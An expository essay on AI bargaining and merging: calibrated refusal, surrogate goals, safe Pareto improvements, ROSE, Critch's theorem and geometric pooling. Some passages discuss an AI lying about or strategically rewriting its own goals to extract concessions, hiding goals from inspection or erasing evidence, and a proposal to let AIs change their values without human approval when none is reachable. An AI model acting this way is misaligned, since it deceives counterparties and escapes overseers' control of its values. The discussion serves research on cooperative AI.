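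*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) presents an economic model in which slow or unreliable verification also causes conflict. One player claims resources, and the other sees the claim imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Some conflict occurs even though both know each other's preferences, because a player that never contested anything would invite the largest possible claims. The risk of conflict rises as the second player sees the claim less accurately.

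### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

An agent can discourage harsh demands without refusing all of them by refusing each with a carefully chosen probability. In *Ultimatum Game* (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains this method with a game in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair. If it accepts every offer, the first player will offer it almost nothing. If it refuses everything below $5, two players with slightly different ideas of fairness will get nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that it accept an offer of q dollars below $5 with probability

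p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01

The second player accepts $4 about 83% of the time. A player who offers $4 and tries to keep $6 can therefore expect $4.98, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. The second player can expect $3.32, more than the nothing it would get by always refusing.

This method would greatly reduce the risk of war between Kokotajlo's two AIs. In the square-root pie, the thumbtack AI thinks the paperclip AI should get 61.8% of the metal, but the paperclip AI demands 66.7%. If the thumbtack AI agrees slightly less than 92.7% of the time, the paperclip AI gains nothing by asking for more than 61.8%. The risk of a breakdown is then about 7%, whereas two rigid commitments would make a breakdown certain.

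The waste is small only because the two ideas of fairness are close. If each AI thought it deserved 80%, each would accept the other's demand less than a quarter of the time. An AI that revised its idea of fairness after each refusal would waste less, but its rivals could exploit it by being stubborn.

People also refuse low offers, but more often than the formula requires. In one set of experiments that Yudkowsky cites, they accepted $4 out of $10 79% of the time, $3 45% of the time and $1 20% of the time. A proposer who offered $1 would have made $1.80 on average, compared with $4.80 from an even split.

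Calibrated refusal requires that the party making a demand can predict the other's response, and that the responding party knows what the demand is worth to its rival. DiGiovanni's main objection is that even if it is irrational to threaten an AI known to follow this policy, the rival may have committed to the threat earlier, when it expected the AI to follow a different policy.

### Making conflict less costly

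The parties could also keep their demands and reduce the damage if those demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer set out the formal theory in 2022. It grew out of surrogate goals, an idea that Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

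Suppose Bob's AI agent manages his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking it unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent gives in 70% of the time and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, the original threat costs him an average of $300 in advertisement damage. With this surrogate goal, that cost falls to zero, and Alice is no worse off.

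DiGiovanni applies a related method to two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and by default the clash leads the second to set off a doomsday device. Each could add a clause to its negotiating program that commits it to fight without doomsday devices if the demands clash and the other program has the same clause. Neither has to lower its demand, and they don't have to agree on what is fair.

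The assumptions are still substantial. Alice must believe that Bob's agent really cares about the burnt money. Bob must also not become more aggressive just because conflict now harms him less, or Alice will refuse to cooperate. Several improvements may be available, and the parties may disagree about which to adopt. Surrogate goals may also have to come before other bargaining commitments, since an agent that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands still has something to lose if a threat is carried out.

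Even finding out whether an improvement exists may be hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study three settings in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* and find efficient algorithms for some versions of the problem. Other versions are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. A possible remedy is to allow surrogate goals without approval when no human can be reached. DiGiovanni's second 2026 text, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, explains how to test current models for bargaining behaviour that would rule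 out such improvements.

Researchers have also tried to give language models a surrogate goal. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They measured whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, now several generations old, each gave in to both threats equally often.

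A prompt that explained the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better. One was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the desired responses. The other used three separate prompts. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version. It didn't see the original threat in the last step, so it couldn't resist more firmly on the grounds that burning the money would do no real harm.

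The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-prompt method changed the models' behaviour in these by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. However, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that this method produced valid answers in only 55 of the 101 threat scenarios. The experiments tested only the agent under threat, not whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

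### A bargaining rule that resists some threats

In 2022, Diffractor proposed a rule under which a party gains nothing from the mere ability to hurt the other. Its name, ROSE, stands for random-order surplus extraction. In the simplest case, the thumbtack AI controls a factory and the paperclip AI can only pay it. The factory has three possible uses:

| Use of the factory | Paperclip AI's payoff | Thumbtack AI's payoff |
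|---|---|---|
| Best joint plan | 70 | 30 |
| Thumbtack AI's favourite | 20 | 40 |
| Sabotage | −50 | 30 |

In Nash's threat game, the thumbtack AI threatens sabotage because this creates the largest gap between the two fallbacks. It gets 90 of the 100 units, and the paperclip AI gets 10. Under ROSE, the paperclip AI gives the thumbtack AI just enough to make the best joint plan worth 40 units to it, the amount the thumbtack AI could get by doing as it liked. The paperclip AI keeps 60. If the paperclip AI would lose 150 units to sabotage instead of 50, the thumbtack AI would get 140 units in the threat game but still 40 under ROSE.

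When both AIs can act, ROSE calculates the result if one of them moves first and claims as much as it can, leaving the other just enough to make it cooperate. It then reverses the order and averages the two results. With more than two parties, it averages over all possible orders.

The basic version assumes that the parties know each other's options and payoffs and can pay each other in a common currency. Without a common currency, there may be several ROSE solutions, and they would have to bargain over which to use. The rule can also give little to a party that invests before it negotiates. A baker who has already baked a loaf that only one customer wants would get almost nothing for it, so an AI should settle the terms before it builds something that only its partner can use.

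An AI can also still gain from some threats under ROSE. Suppose an action would benefit one AI by 10 units and harm the other by 100. Under ROSE, the second AI gives the first 10 units not to take it. The amount depends on how much the first AI wants to take the action, so an AI could get more by learning to enjoy sabotage. If sabotage were worth 80 to the thumbtack AI in the factory example, it would get 80 units under ROSE instead of 40.

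### Changing one's own goals before the talks

In a 2025 online discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that secure joint construction could encourage this kind of self-modification. Ngo imagines an AI that demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry if it doesn't get any. The claim may start as a lie, but the AI could then rebuild itself, while its rival watches, so that it really does get angry. The inspection would confirm the anger and strengthen the AI's bargaining position.

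Suppose a thumbtack AI and a paperclip AI each value every tonne of metal equally and get nothing without a deal, so they would normally split the metal 50–50. The thumbtack AI changes itself so that it would rather have no deal than a share below 80%. The paperclip AI now does better to accept 20% than to get nothing. The changed AI still wants thumbtacks, so by its original goals it has gained an extra 30% of the metal. A perfect inspection would expose the lies in the distortion games, but it would not defeat this tactic, because the new preferences are real. If both AIs change themselves in this way, no division is acceptable to both, and they are back in a commitment race.

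Dai replied that the AIs should base the merger on their original goals, whatever their present goals are. They could agree on a way to find out the original goals, perhaps from historical records or by reconstructing how each AI was trained. Dai added that a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at its rival's real goals anyway.

Ngo doubted this because an AI can put as much intelligence into deception as an equally intelligent rival puts into detecting it. The AI's behaviour when it was less capable would be easier to read, but the rival still couldn't easily tell whether it had sincerely changed since then or had only become better at hiding its goals. Ngo also noted that AIs that could reliably infer each other's goals would not need secure joint construction to prove those goals.

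Another participant suggested that AIs might develop a way to reveal their internals that works only if both do it at once. The participant said that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place so that, if a flock of geese set off the radar, the spies could report that no attack was under way. Mutual disclosure would expose a lie about an AI's present goals, but it would show that the AI had deliberately changed its goals only if it also covered the AI's history. An AI that planned such a change could try to erase the evidence before the disclosure.

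Refusing unfair demands some of the time would remove some of the incentive to make them. Yudkowsky considers a robot whose code makes it reject any offer below $9 out of $10. If somebody designed it that way to get more money, one should offer it $9 no more than about 55% of the time, so that the designer doesn't gain from it. If the robot is a natural feature of the environment, there is nobody to discourage, and one may as well pay the $9. An AI facing a furious rival likewise has to judge whether somebody designed the fury to get better terms.

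## Merging agents that hold different beliefs, 2017 to 2021

Harsanyi's theorem covers parties that want different things but assign the same probabilities to events. AIs trained by different developers on different data may also disagree about the facts. Dai's 2008 post on paperclips and staples includes a second example, in which such a disagreement prevents a merger.

Two AIs find an alien artifact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they may try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence.

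If the AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects to gain 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they first merge into an agent that averages their beliefs, that agent gives each guess a 45% chance. A guess is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 to it, less than the 2 it takes to try one, so the joint agent tries neither. AIs that foresaw this would refuse to merge.

### Why no coherent compromise satisfies both

Economists had already proved that other ways of combining beliefs have similar problems. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered groups that combine their members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and, separately, their values into one utility function. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and to make only Pareto optimal choices. The only procedures that meet both requirements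 are dictatorial, meaning that the group adopts one member's beliefs and ignores everyone else's.

For example, suppose the paperclip AI is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow and the thumbtack AI is 90% sure that it won't. Plan A turns a stock of metal into paperclips if it rains and thumbtacks if it doesn't, and plan B does the reverse. Both AIs prefer plan A. A coherent joint agent can share this preference only if it thinks rain is likely and prefers paperclips, or thinks rain is unlikely and prefers thumbtacks. Either way, it sides with one AI on both the facts and the goal. If it compromises by giving rain a 50% chance, or by valuing both products equally, it is indifferent between the plans.

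Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, studied agents that form their own probabilities and maximise expected utility. He proved that if the joint agent must share every strict preference common to all the parties, it has to copy one party's probabilities or utilities. No joint agent can satisfy a slightly stronger condition, which also covers cases where some parties are indifferent. Mongin notes an exception for parties that have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

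### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

Mongin thought the fault lay in the requirement to follow unanimous preferences. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country that could have a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their backward way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but they can't all be right about what it will do. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge.

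*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 and prefers to fight. If they agreed that the odds were even, each would expect −2.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the joint agent to follow unanimous preferences only when the parties agree on the probabilities of the relevant outcomes. They prove that a coherent joint agent can meet this condition, and that any agent that does so must use a weighted sum of the parties' utilities and a weighted sum of their probabilities. In the safe example, the agent that averages the AIs' beliefs and leaves the safe shut meets the condition.

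A government or an arbitrator may have good reason to overrule spurious unanimity, but a merger between AIs needs their consent. Each AI will judge the terms by its own beliefs, however mistaken the other thinks those beliefs are.

### Critch's theorem

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a joint agent must do for its policy to be Pareto optimal when each party judges that policy by its own beliefs. A policy here assigns an action to every possible history of observations. The theorem assumes that the joint agent acts for a fixed number of steps and remembers everything, and that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

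The theorem states that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither negative and adding up to 1, such that at every step the joint agent picks the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂]

Here, o is everything the joint agent has observed so far and a is everything it has done. P₁(o | a) is the probability of those observations given those actions, under party 1's original beliefs. E₁[U₁] is the utility party 1 would now expect from the action after updating its own beliefs on the same observations. The second half is the same for party 2.

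The proof has three steps. First, the joint agent can choose randomly between policies before it starts, so the set of expected utilities it can give the parties is convex. Every Pareto optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum, as in the earlier argument about the frontier. Here the sum is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], with each expectation taken before the joint agent has seen anything.

Next, imagine a world that begins with a hidden coin toss that lands on side 1 with probability w₁. If it does, the world works as party 1 believes and only party 1's utility counts. Otherwise, the world works as party 2 believes and only party 2's utility counts. A policy's expected utility in this world equals the weighted sum from the first step, so the Pareto optimal policies are those a single agent in that world would choose.

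Finally, such an agent learns about the coin from what it sees. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on side 1 is proportional to w₁ · P₁(o | a), the factor that multiplies party 1's expected utility in the formula.

The joint agent must therefore use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predicted what the agent has observed. If both parties have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

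The formula avoids the impossibility results by dropping some of their assumptions. Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that the group's values depend only on its members' values, but here the weights on those values also depend on how well each member predicts. Mongin assumes that an outcome is worth the same to the joint agent whatever the state of the world, but here its worth depends on the hidden coin. Critch's joint agent still maximises expected utility in the imaginary world. In the real world, its priorities shift whenever it sees something the parties predicted differently, even if neither party cares about it.

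Critch suggests that some people may work in a similar way. If someone is torn between several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, learning about the world could shift them towards one set of values, which might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch illustrates the theorem with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Neither cares about the cake's colour, and each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and 10% sure that it will look green, and Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

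An equal split is worth 20 to each. But the robot could give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this bet on the colour to the equal split. This is another case of spurious unanimity, and a Pareto optimal robot has to act on it.

With equal starting weights, the formula produces this policy. If the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3.

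No fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob the 27 they each expect from the bet. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot always gives Bob the whole cake, and if it is above 2/3, it always gives it to Alice. Between those values, it always splits the cake. At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could let the colour decide between those two, but Alice would never get more than half. Likewise, Bob would never get more than half at 2/3. Under any fixed weights, then, at least one of them expects 20 or less.

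Betting is worthwhile only if the disagreement is large enough. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to each. The robot's weights would move to 0.6 and 0.4, and it would still split the cake.

### Opening the safe

The post about the safe doesn't specify who gets the contents. Suppose they go to the AI whose guess opens the safe. Suppose also that each AI thinks the other's guess is almost certain to fail, and that $1 is worth 2 to whichever AI gets to use it. Critch's joint agent judges each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it. Each guess is then worth 2.7 and costs 2, so the joint agent tries both, and each AI expects 2.7, as it would alone.

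If the joint agent can try the guesses one at a time, both AIs can do better than that. Suppose it tries the first AI's guess first and the safe opens. The first AI's weight rises to nearly 1, so that AI gets the contents and the second dollar, which the joint agent no longer needs to spend. The first AI therefore expects 0.9 × (3 + 2) = 4.5. The second AI still expects 2.7, because it is almost certain that the first guess will fail and its own turn will come. If the AIs toss a coin for who goes first, each expects 3.6.

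Suppose instead that both AIs benefit equally from the safe's contents, whoever opens it, and from anything else the money buys. They then have the same goal and disagree only about the facts. With equal starting weights, Critch's formula amounts to averaging their beliefs, so the joint agent again leaves the safe shut, but this time neither AI has reason to object. If they stayed separate, each would spend its own dollar on the safe, think the other was wasting one, and expect 2.7. The joint agent spends both dollars elsewhere, which gives each AI 4. Dai's example is therefore an objection to merging only when the AIs compete for the contents, and in that case Critch's formula solves the problem.

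### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, presented the theorem at the machine learning conference NeurIPS and added a small experiment. They used a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which a program moves across an icy grid. One party wanted the program to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed, while the other preferred goal 2 and believed the ice would make 20% of moves go astray. The researchers gave the program both parties' beliefs and goals, and calculated its policy in advance.

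In a world without slips, the program first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The first party had been certain of those successes, while the second had given them a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the odds had moved about sixfold in the first party's favour. In a world with slips, the first move happened to be a slip. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the program headed for goal 2.

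Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party would expect at each point by running 100 simulations of the world as that party imagined it. In the world without slips, the second party stayed optimistic until the program turned, and then its forecast fell sharply. The researchers worried that a party in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation.

The experiment shows that a program can carry out the calculation, but not that real parties would agree to it. A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that they would, because people often prefer a fair outcome to one that is Pareto optimal but favours the other side. The reviewer also pointed out that the method requires knowing the parties' beliefs, which they may be unwilling or unable to describe precisely.

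### How a party loses its influence

A party can lose nearly all its influence through small errors. Suppose the joint agent repeatedly observes whether some event happens, and it happens 60% of the time. One party expected that rate, and the other expected 50%. After 300 observations, the ratio of the parties' weights has shifted by a factor of about 420 against the second party. If they started with equal weights, the second party's weight is now about 0.2%. The event could be something neither party cares about, such as whether it rains on a distant planet.

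Both parties accept this risk in advance because each expects to predict better than the other. Once the bets are settled, the loser would like to get out of the contract. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, acknowledge that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them at that point. They also note that the parties usually continue to exist alongside the system they have built, which the paper's model leaves out. The losing AI can't leave after a completed merger, but it still can during the handover, which is another reason to keep the joint agent switched off until it has received everything.

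A party may also lie about its beliefs. Critch lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem, although another NeurIPS reviewer suggested that the formula discourages lying because a party gains weight by predicting well. The cake example shows how a party can still gain by lying. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and Bob is honest, but Alice claims that red and green are equally likely. If the robot sees red, her weight becomes 0.83 and she still gets the whole cake. If it sees green, her weight becomes 0.36 instead of 0.1, so the robot splits the cake. She now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob gets nothing if the cake is red and half if it is green, so he expects 18.

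Bob can protect himself by telling the same lie. The robot then always splits the cake, and each gets 20. Alice and Bob are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and if both lie they lose the gain from the bet.

### When the joint agent knows better

Pitis objects that the outcome is worse for the parties as a group when the joint agent has better information than they do. In the cake example, Alice and Bob expect a total of 54 from the bet. But the bet gives the whole cake to one person, who values it at 30, so they can't both be right. If the robot knows that both colours are equally likely, it knows that the bet is worth 15 to each of them and the equal split is worth 20 to each, but it would have to carry out the bet anyway.

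This is a strong objection for a system that serves the public, and it resembles Mongin's argument about the bridge. It has less force for AIs negotiating a merger. If they trusted the joint agent's information, they could adopt it as their own and would no longer disagree. Otherwise, they would reject a design that relies on it in favour of one that lets them bet.

Pitis concludes that we should try to bring the parties' probabilities together first. The theorem already assumes that the parties have learned what they can from each other. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents have the same prior, and each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows its own, and so on, then the two probabilities must be equal. So after this learning, only agents with different priors, like the AIs in the safe example, can still disagree.

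Combining beliefs before the parties have talked can give a badly wrong answer, as Mongin shows with an urn in which 1% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. A person who drew a white ball will answer 1%. If both answer 1%, any average of their answers is also 1%, but a listener who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the total is certainly even.

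AIs with private evidence therefore have something to trade with each other. Critch suggests that Alice might accept a lower weight in return for information from Bob that improves her own beliefs, but leaves open how they would agree on how much weight she gives up.

### Multiplying beliefs instead of averaging them

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks which joint agents are coherent and also update their beliefs correctly when they learn something. Averaging does not produce correct updates, because the result depends on whether one averages before or after the news arrives. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the second gentleman is reckless and values his own death at 0 instead of −5. One of three things is true: the first gentleman is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first gentleman gives these probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%,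 and the second gives them 15%, 15% and 70%. Then both learn that the second gentleman does not have a better weapon.

The table compares averaging with geometric pooling, which multiplies the parties' probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With unequal weights, it first raises each probability to the power of its party's weight. The last column uses the average of the two gentlemen's utilities, where not dueling is worth 0.

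| Method | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Better weapon | Value of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, before the news | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | −0.75 |
| Update each, then average | 72.2% | 27.8% | 0% | −0.19 |
| Average, then update | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Geometric pooling, before the news | 50.4% | 12.2% | 37.4% | −0.74 |
| Geometric pooling, after the news | 80.5% | 19.5% | 0% | 0.01 |

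The group would reject the duel if the gentlemen averaged their beliefs after hearing the news, but it would fight if they averaged first and the group then updated. The order matters because the first gentleman had given the news a 90% chance and the second only 30%. If they average first, Bayes' rule then gives the first gentleman's beliefs three times the weight of the second's, as Critch's formula does. Averaging after the news weights them equally. Geometric pooling gives the same result in either order, because updating only multiplies each gentleman's remaining probabilities by a constant, and the constants disappear when the results are rescaled.

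So two AIs that planned to average their beliefs would have a reason to hurry or delay the merger, depending on what they expected to learn. They would not have that reason if they used geometric pooling instead.

Dietrich proves that exactly one family of methods meets three conditions, except in a special case with only two possible states of the world. The joint agent must update by Bayes' rule. Its preferences must not jump when the parties' preferences change slightly. When the parties hold identical beliefs about everything and are all indifferent between two options, it must be indifferent too. These methods take a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and pool their beliefs geometrically.

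The third condition is much weaker than the usual requirement to follow unanimous preferences, and even weaker than the requirement Gilboa and colleagues use. Dietrich defends it with an example in which everyone believes that Brexit would harm the British economy. Some believe it because they think government advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Their shared belief rests on contradictory beliefs about the advisers, so Dietrich would not require the group to act on it.

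The drawback is that the joint agent may reject a plan that every party prefers in advance. Before the news, both gentlemen want to fight, but the group does not. In the cake example, geometric pooling gives red and green a 50% chance each, so a robot that weights Alice's and Bob's utilities equally splits the cake. Alice and Bob would each expect 20 from this robot and 27 from Critch's, so neither would choose it.

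Geometric pooling does even worse than averaging in the safe example. Suppose there are 1,000 combinations, and each AI spreads its remaining 10% evenly over the other 999. Each AI then gives the other's guess only a 0.01% chance, which pulls the pooled probability of each guess down to about 8%. Both AIs are 90% sure that one of the two guesses is right, but the joint agent gives that only a 16% chance. If the AIs had listed just two possibilities, that one of them is right or that neither is, the same method would have given the first a 90% chance. Dietrich acknowledges that averaging is less sensitive to how finely one divides the possibilities, provided the parties' own beliefs don't change with the division. AIs that pooled geometrically would first have to agree on a list of possibilities, and they could argue over that list as they might over the weights.

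## Whether a joint agent may prefer a fair lottery, 2022 to 2025

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the joint agent is coherent. Some economists and AI researchers think the joint agent should violate the independence axiom to be fair, even if the parties agree on every probability.

### Diamond's objection

The objection goes back to Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Epstein and Segal retell his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992). A government has one good that it can't divide, and two identical people, A and B, want it. The government could give the good to A or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Many people would prefer the toss because it gives both a chance.

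The independence axiom rules out this preference for a coin toss. A government that cares equally about both people is indifferent between "A gets it" and "B gets it". Mixing each option half and half with "B gets it" turns the first into the coin toss and leaves the second unchanged. The axiom requires the government to remain indifferent, so it can't prefer the toss. A coherent agent may prefer an even chance of $2 or nothing to a certain $1, but it can't prefer a gamble to each of its possible prizes.

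Harsanyi replied in 1975 by asking why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature", which already gives people different talents and circumstances at random. This reply is weak when agents merge, because each party compares the terms with what it could get alone. The staple AI in Dai's example would refuse any joint agent that was certain to make paperclips, however fair its own earlier chances had been.

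Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other conditions. If the group is indifferent between two options, a lottery with odds of 1/3 to 2/3 must be as good as one with the odds reversed. If, in addition, some members prefer one option and some the other, the group must prefer an even lottery to both. Combined with continuity and a Pareto condition, these imply that the group maximises a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. With two members whom the group treats alike, one such function is

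λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. As λ approaches 1, the function approaches the square of the sum, which ranks options as Harsanyi's equal-weight sum does. At λ = 0, it ranks options by the product. In Diamond's example, giving the good to one person scores λ, and a fair toss scores (1 + λ)/2, which is always higher.

### Geometric rationality

In 2022, the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed a similar rule under the name geometric rationality. The joint agent maximises the weighted geometric mean of its members' expected utilities:

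E[U₁]^w₁ × E[U₂]^w₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Suppose a paperclip AI gets a share x of some metal, a thumbtack AI gets the rest, and each AI values every tonne equally. The weighted geometric mean of their shares is x^w₁ × (1 − x)^w₂, which is zero if either AI gets nothing. It is largest when w₁/x = w₂/(1 − x), which gives x = w₁, so each AI's share equals its weight.

| Paperclip AI's weight | Its share under a weighted sum | Its share under a geometric mean |
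|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.5 | Any share | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% |

Scott Alexander's "60-40 mix" therefore works as a pair of weights if the joint agent is geometrically rational.

If the parties have equal weights and each party's utility is measured from its disagreement payoff, the rule gives the Nash bargaining solution, because maximising the square root of a product also maximises the product. Unequal weights give the weighted version of Nash's solution that favours the more patient bargainer.

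Garrabrant argues that the Nash solution reconciles utilitarianism and egalitarianism. When utilities are scaled as Shapley described in 1969, the Nash deal maximises the sum of the parties' utilities, so a utilitarian would choose it. On these scales it also gives both parties the same utility, and no deal could give both more. An egalitarian would therefore choose it too, because an egalitarian maximises the utility of whoever is worse off.

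The result depends on the zero points of the utilities but not on their units. If the paperclip AI's utility were 1 + x instead of x, the product (1 + x)(1 − x) would be largest at x = 0, and the thumbtack AI would get all the metal. Garrabrant suggests taking the zero points from some default outcome. Merging AIs could use the disagreement point, if they can agree on what it is.

If the AIs can't divide the metal, giving it all to one of them scores 0 and a fair coin toss scores 0.5. A geometrically rational agent therefore prefers the toss, which violates independence. A gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth satisfies independence, because taking the logarithm of each outcome before averaging makes logarithmic wealth an ordinary utility function. The geometrically rational agent averages each member's utility first and then multiplies the averages.

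### Alice, Bob and the job in California

Garrabrant defends the violation with the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Bob already does so well on average that it seems fair to let Alice have her way if there is no offer.

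Under the independence axiom, the chance of California can't reverse the ranking of Atlanta and Boston. The table uses invented utilities and equal weights to show how the ranking can reverse under the geometric rule. California is worth 10 to Bob and 2 to Alice.

| Plan | Bob's expected utility | Alice's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 2 | 8 |
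| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 2.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 2 | 17.6 |

With these numbers, Atlanta becomes the better fallback once the chance of California is above 5/9.

If the offer doesn't come, the couple still goes to Atlanta, because it still takes into account that Bob might have got the job. Garrabrant calls such an agent updateless. In a comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, he says that every argument for utility theory he knows of assumes that agents stop caring about possibilities once they observe that they didn't happen.

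One reader objected that Bob could compensate Alice instead, for example by promising her something valuable if they end up in Boston. Garrabrant agreed that a couple who could freely transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities and compensate each other in this way. He had chosen the example of where to live because compensation is difficult for a decision that big, though it may be easier for AIs that own metal.

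Another reader argued that the couple doesn't violate independence if outcomes include past events. "Atlanta after a job offer" and "Atlanta without a job offer" then count as different outcomes, and the couple can have a utility function that follows Bob's preferences if the offer came and Alice's if it didn't. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay in favour of dropping the axiom, objects that one could excuse any behaviour this way, so the axiom would forbid nothing.

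The reader's utility function also has a practical drawback. After an offer, an agent with this function would accept a huge loss for Alice in exchange for a tiny gain for Bob. Without an offer, it would accept a huge loss for Bob in exchange for a tiny gain for Alice. If both cases were equally likely, Alice and Bob would both expect to do better with an agent that refused such trades.

A coherent agent can carry out the couple's plan without this drawback. The earlier method for turning a Nash deal into weights makes each party's weight inversely proportional to its gain. Bob gains 8.2 and Alice gains 2.2, so Bob's weight is 0.21 and Alice's is 0.79. The weighted sum is 3.69 for California, 2.58 for Atlanta and 2.42 for Boston, so the agent chooses California if it is available and Atlanta otherwise. If California had never been possible, the same method would have given weights of 1/3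 and 2/3, and the agent would have chosen Boston. The agent satisfies independence once its weights are fixed, even though the couple's way of choosing them violates it.

### Ngo's cake

In 2025, Richard Ngo made a related argument about two expected utility maximisers, also called Alice and Bob, who each value every extra piece of cake equally. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, Ngo sees only three possibilities:

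- The agent gives Alice all the cake.
- The agent gives Bob all the cake.
- The agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so the slightest incentive could lead it to give one of them everything.

Ngo finds all three unsatisfactory. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to choose between the first two, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its possible outcomes, and the loser would have a strong incentive to break the deal. Ngo concludes that the merged agent has no way to respect each party's interests separately. He cites Garrabrant's rejection of the independence axiom as a response to this kind of problem.

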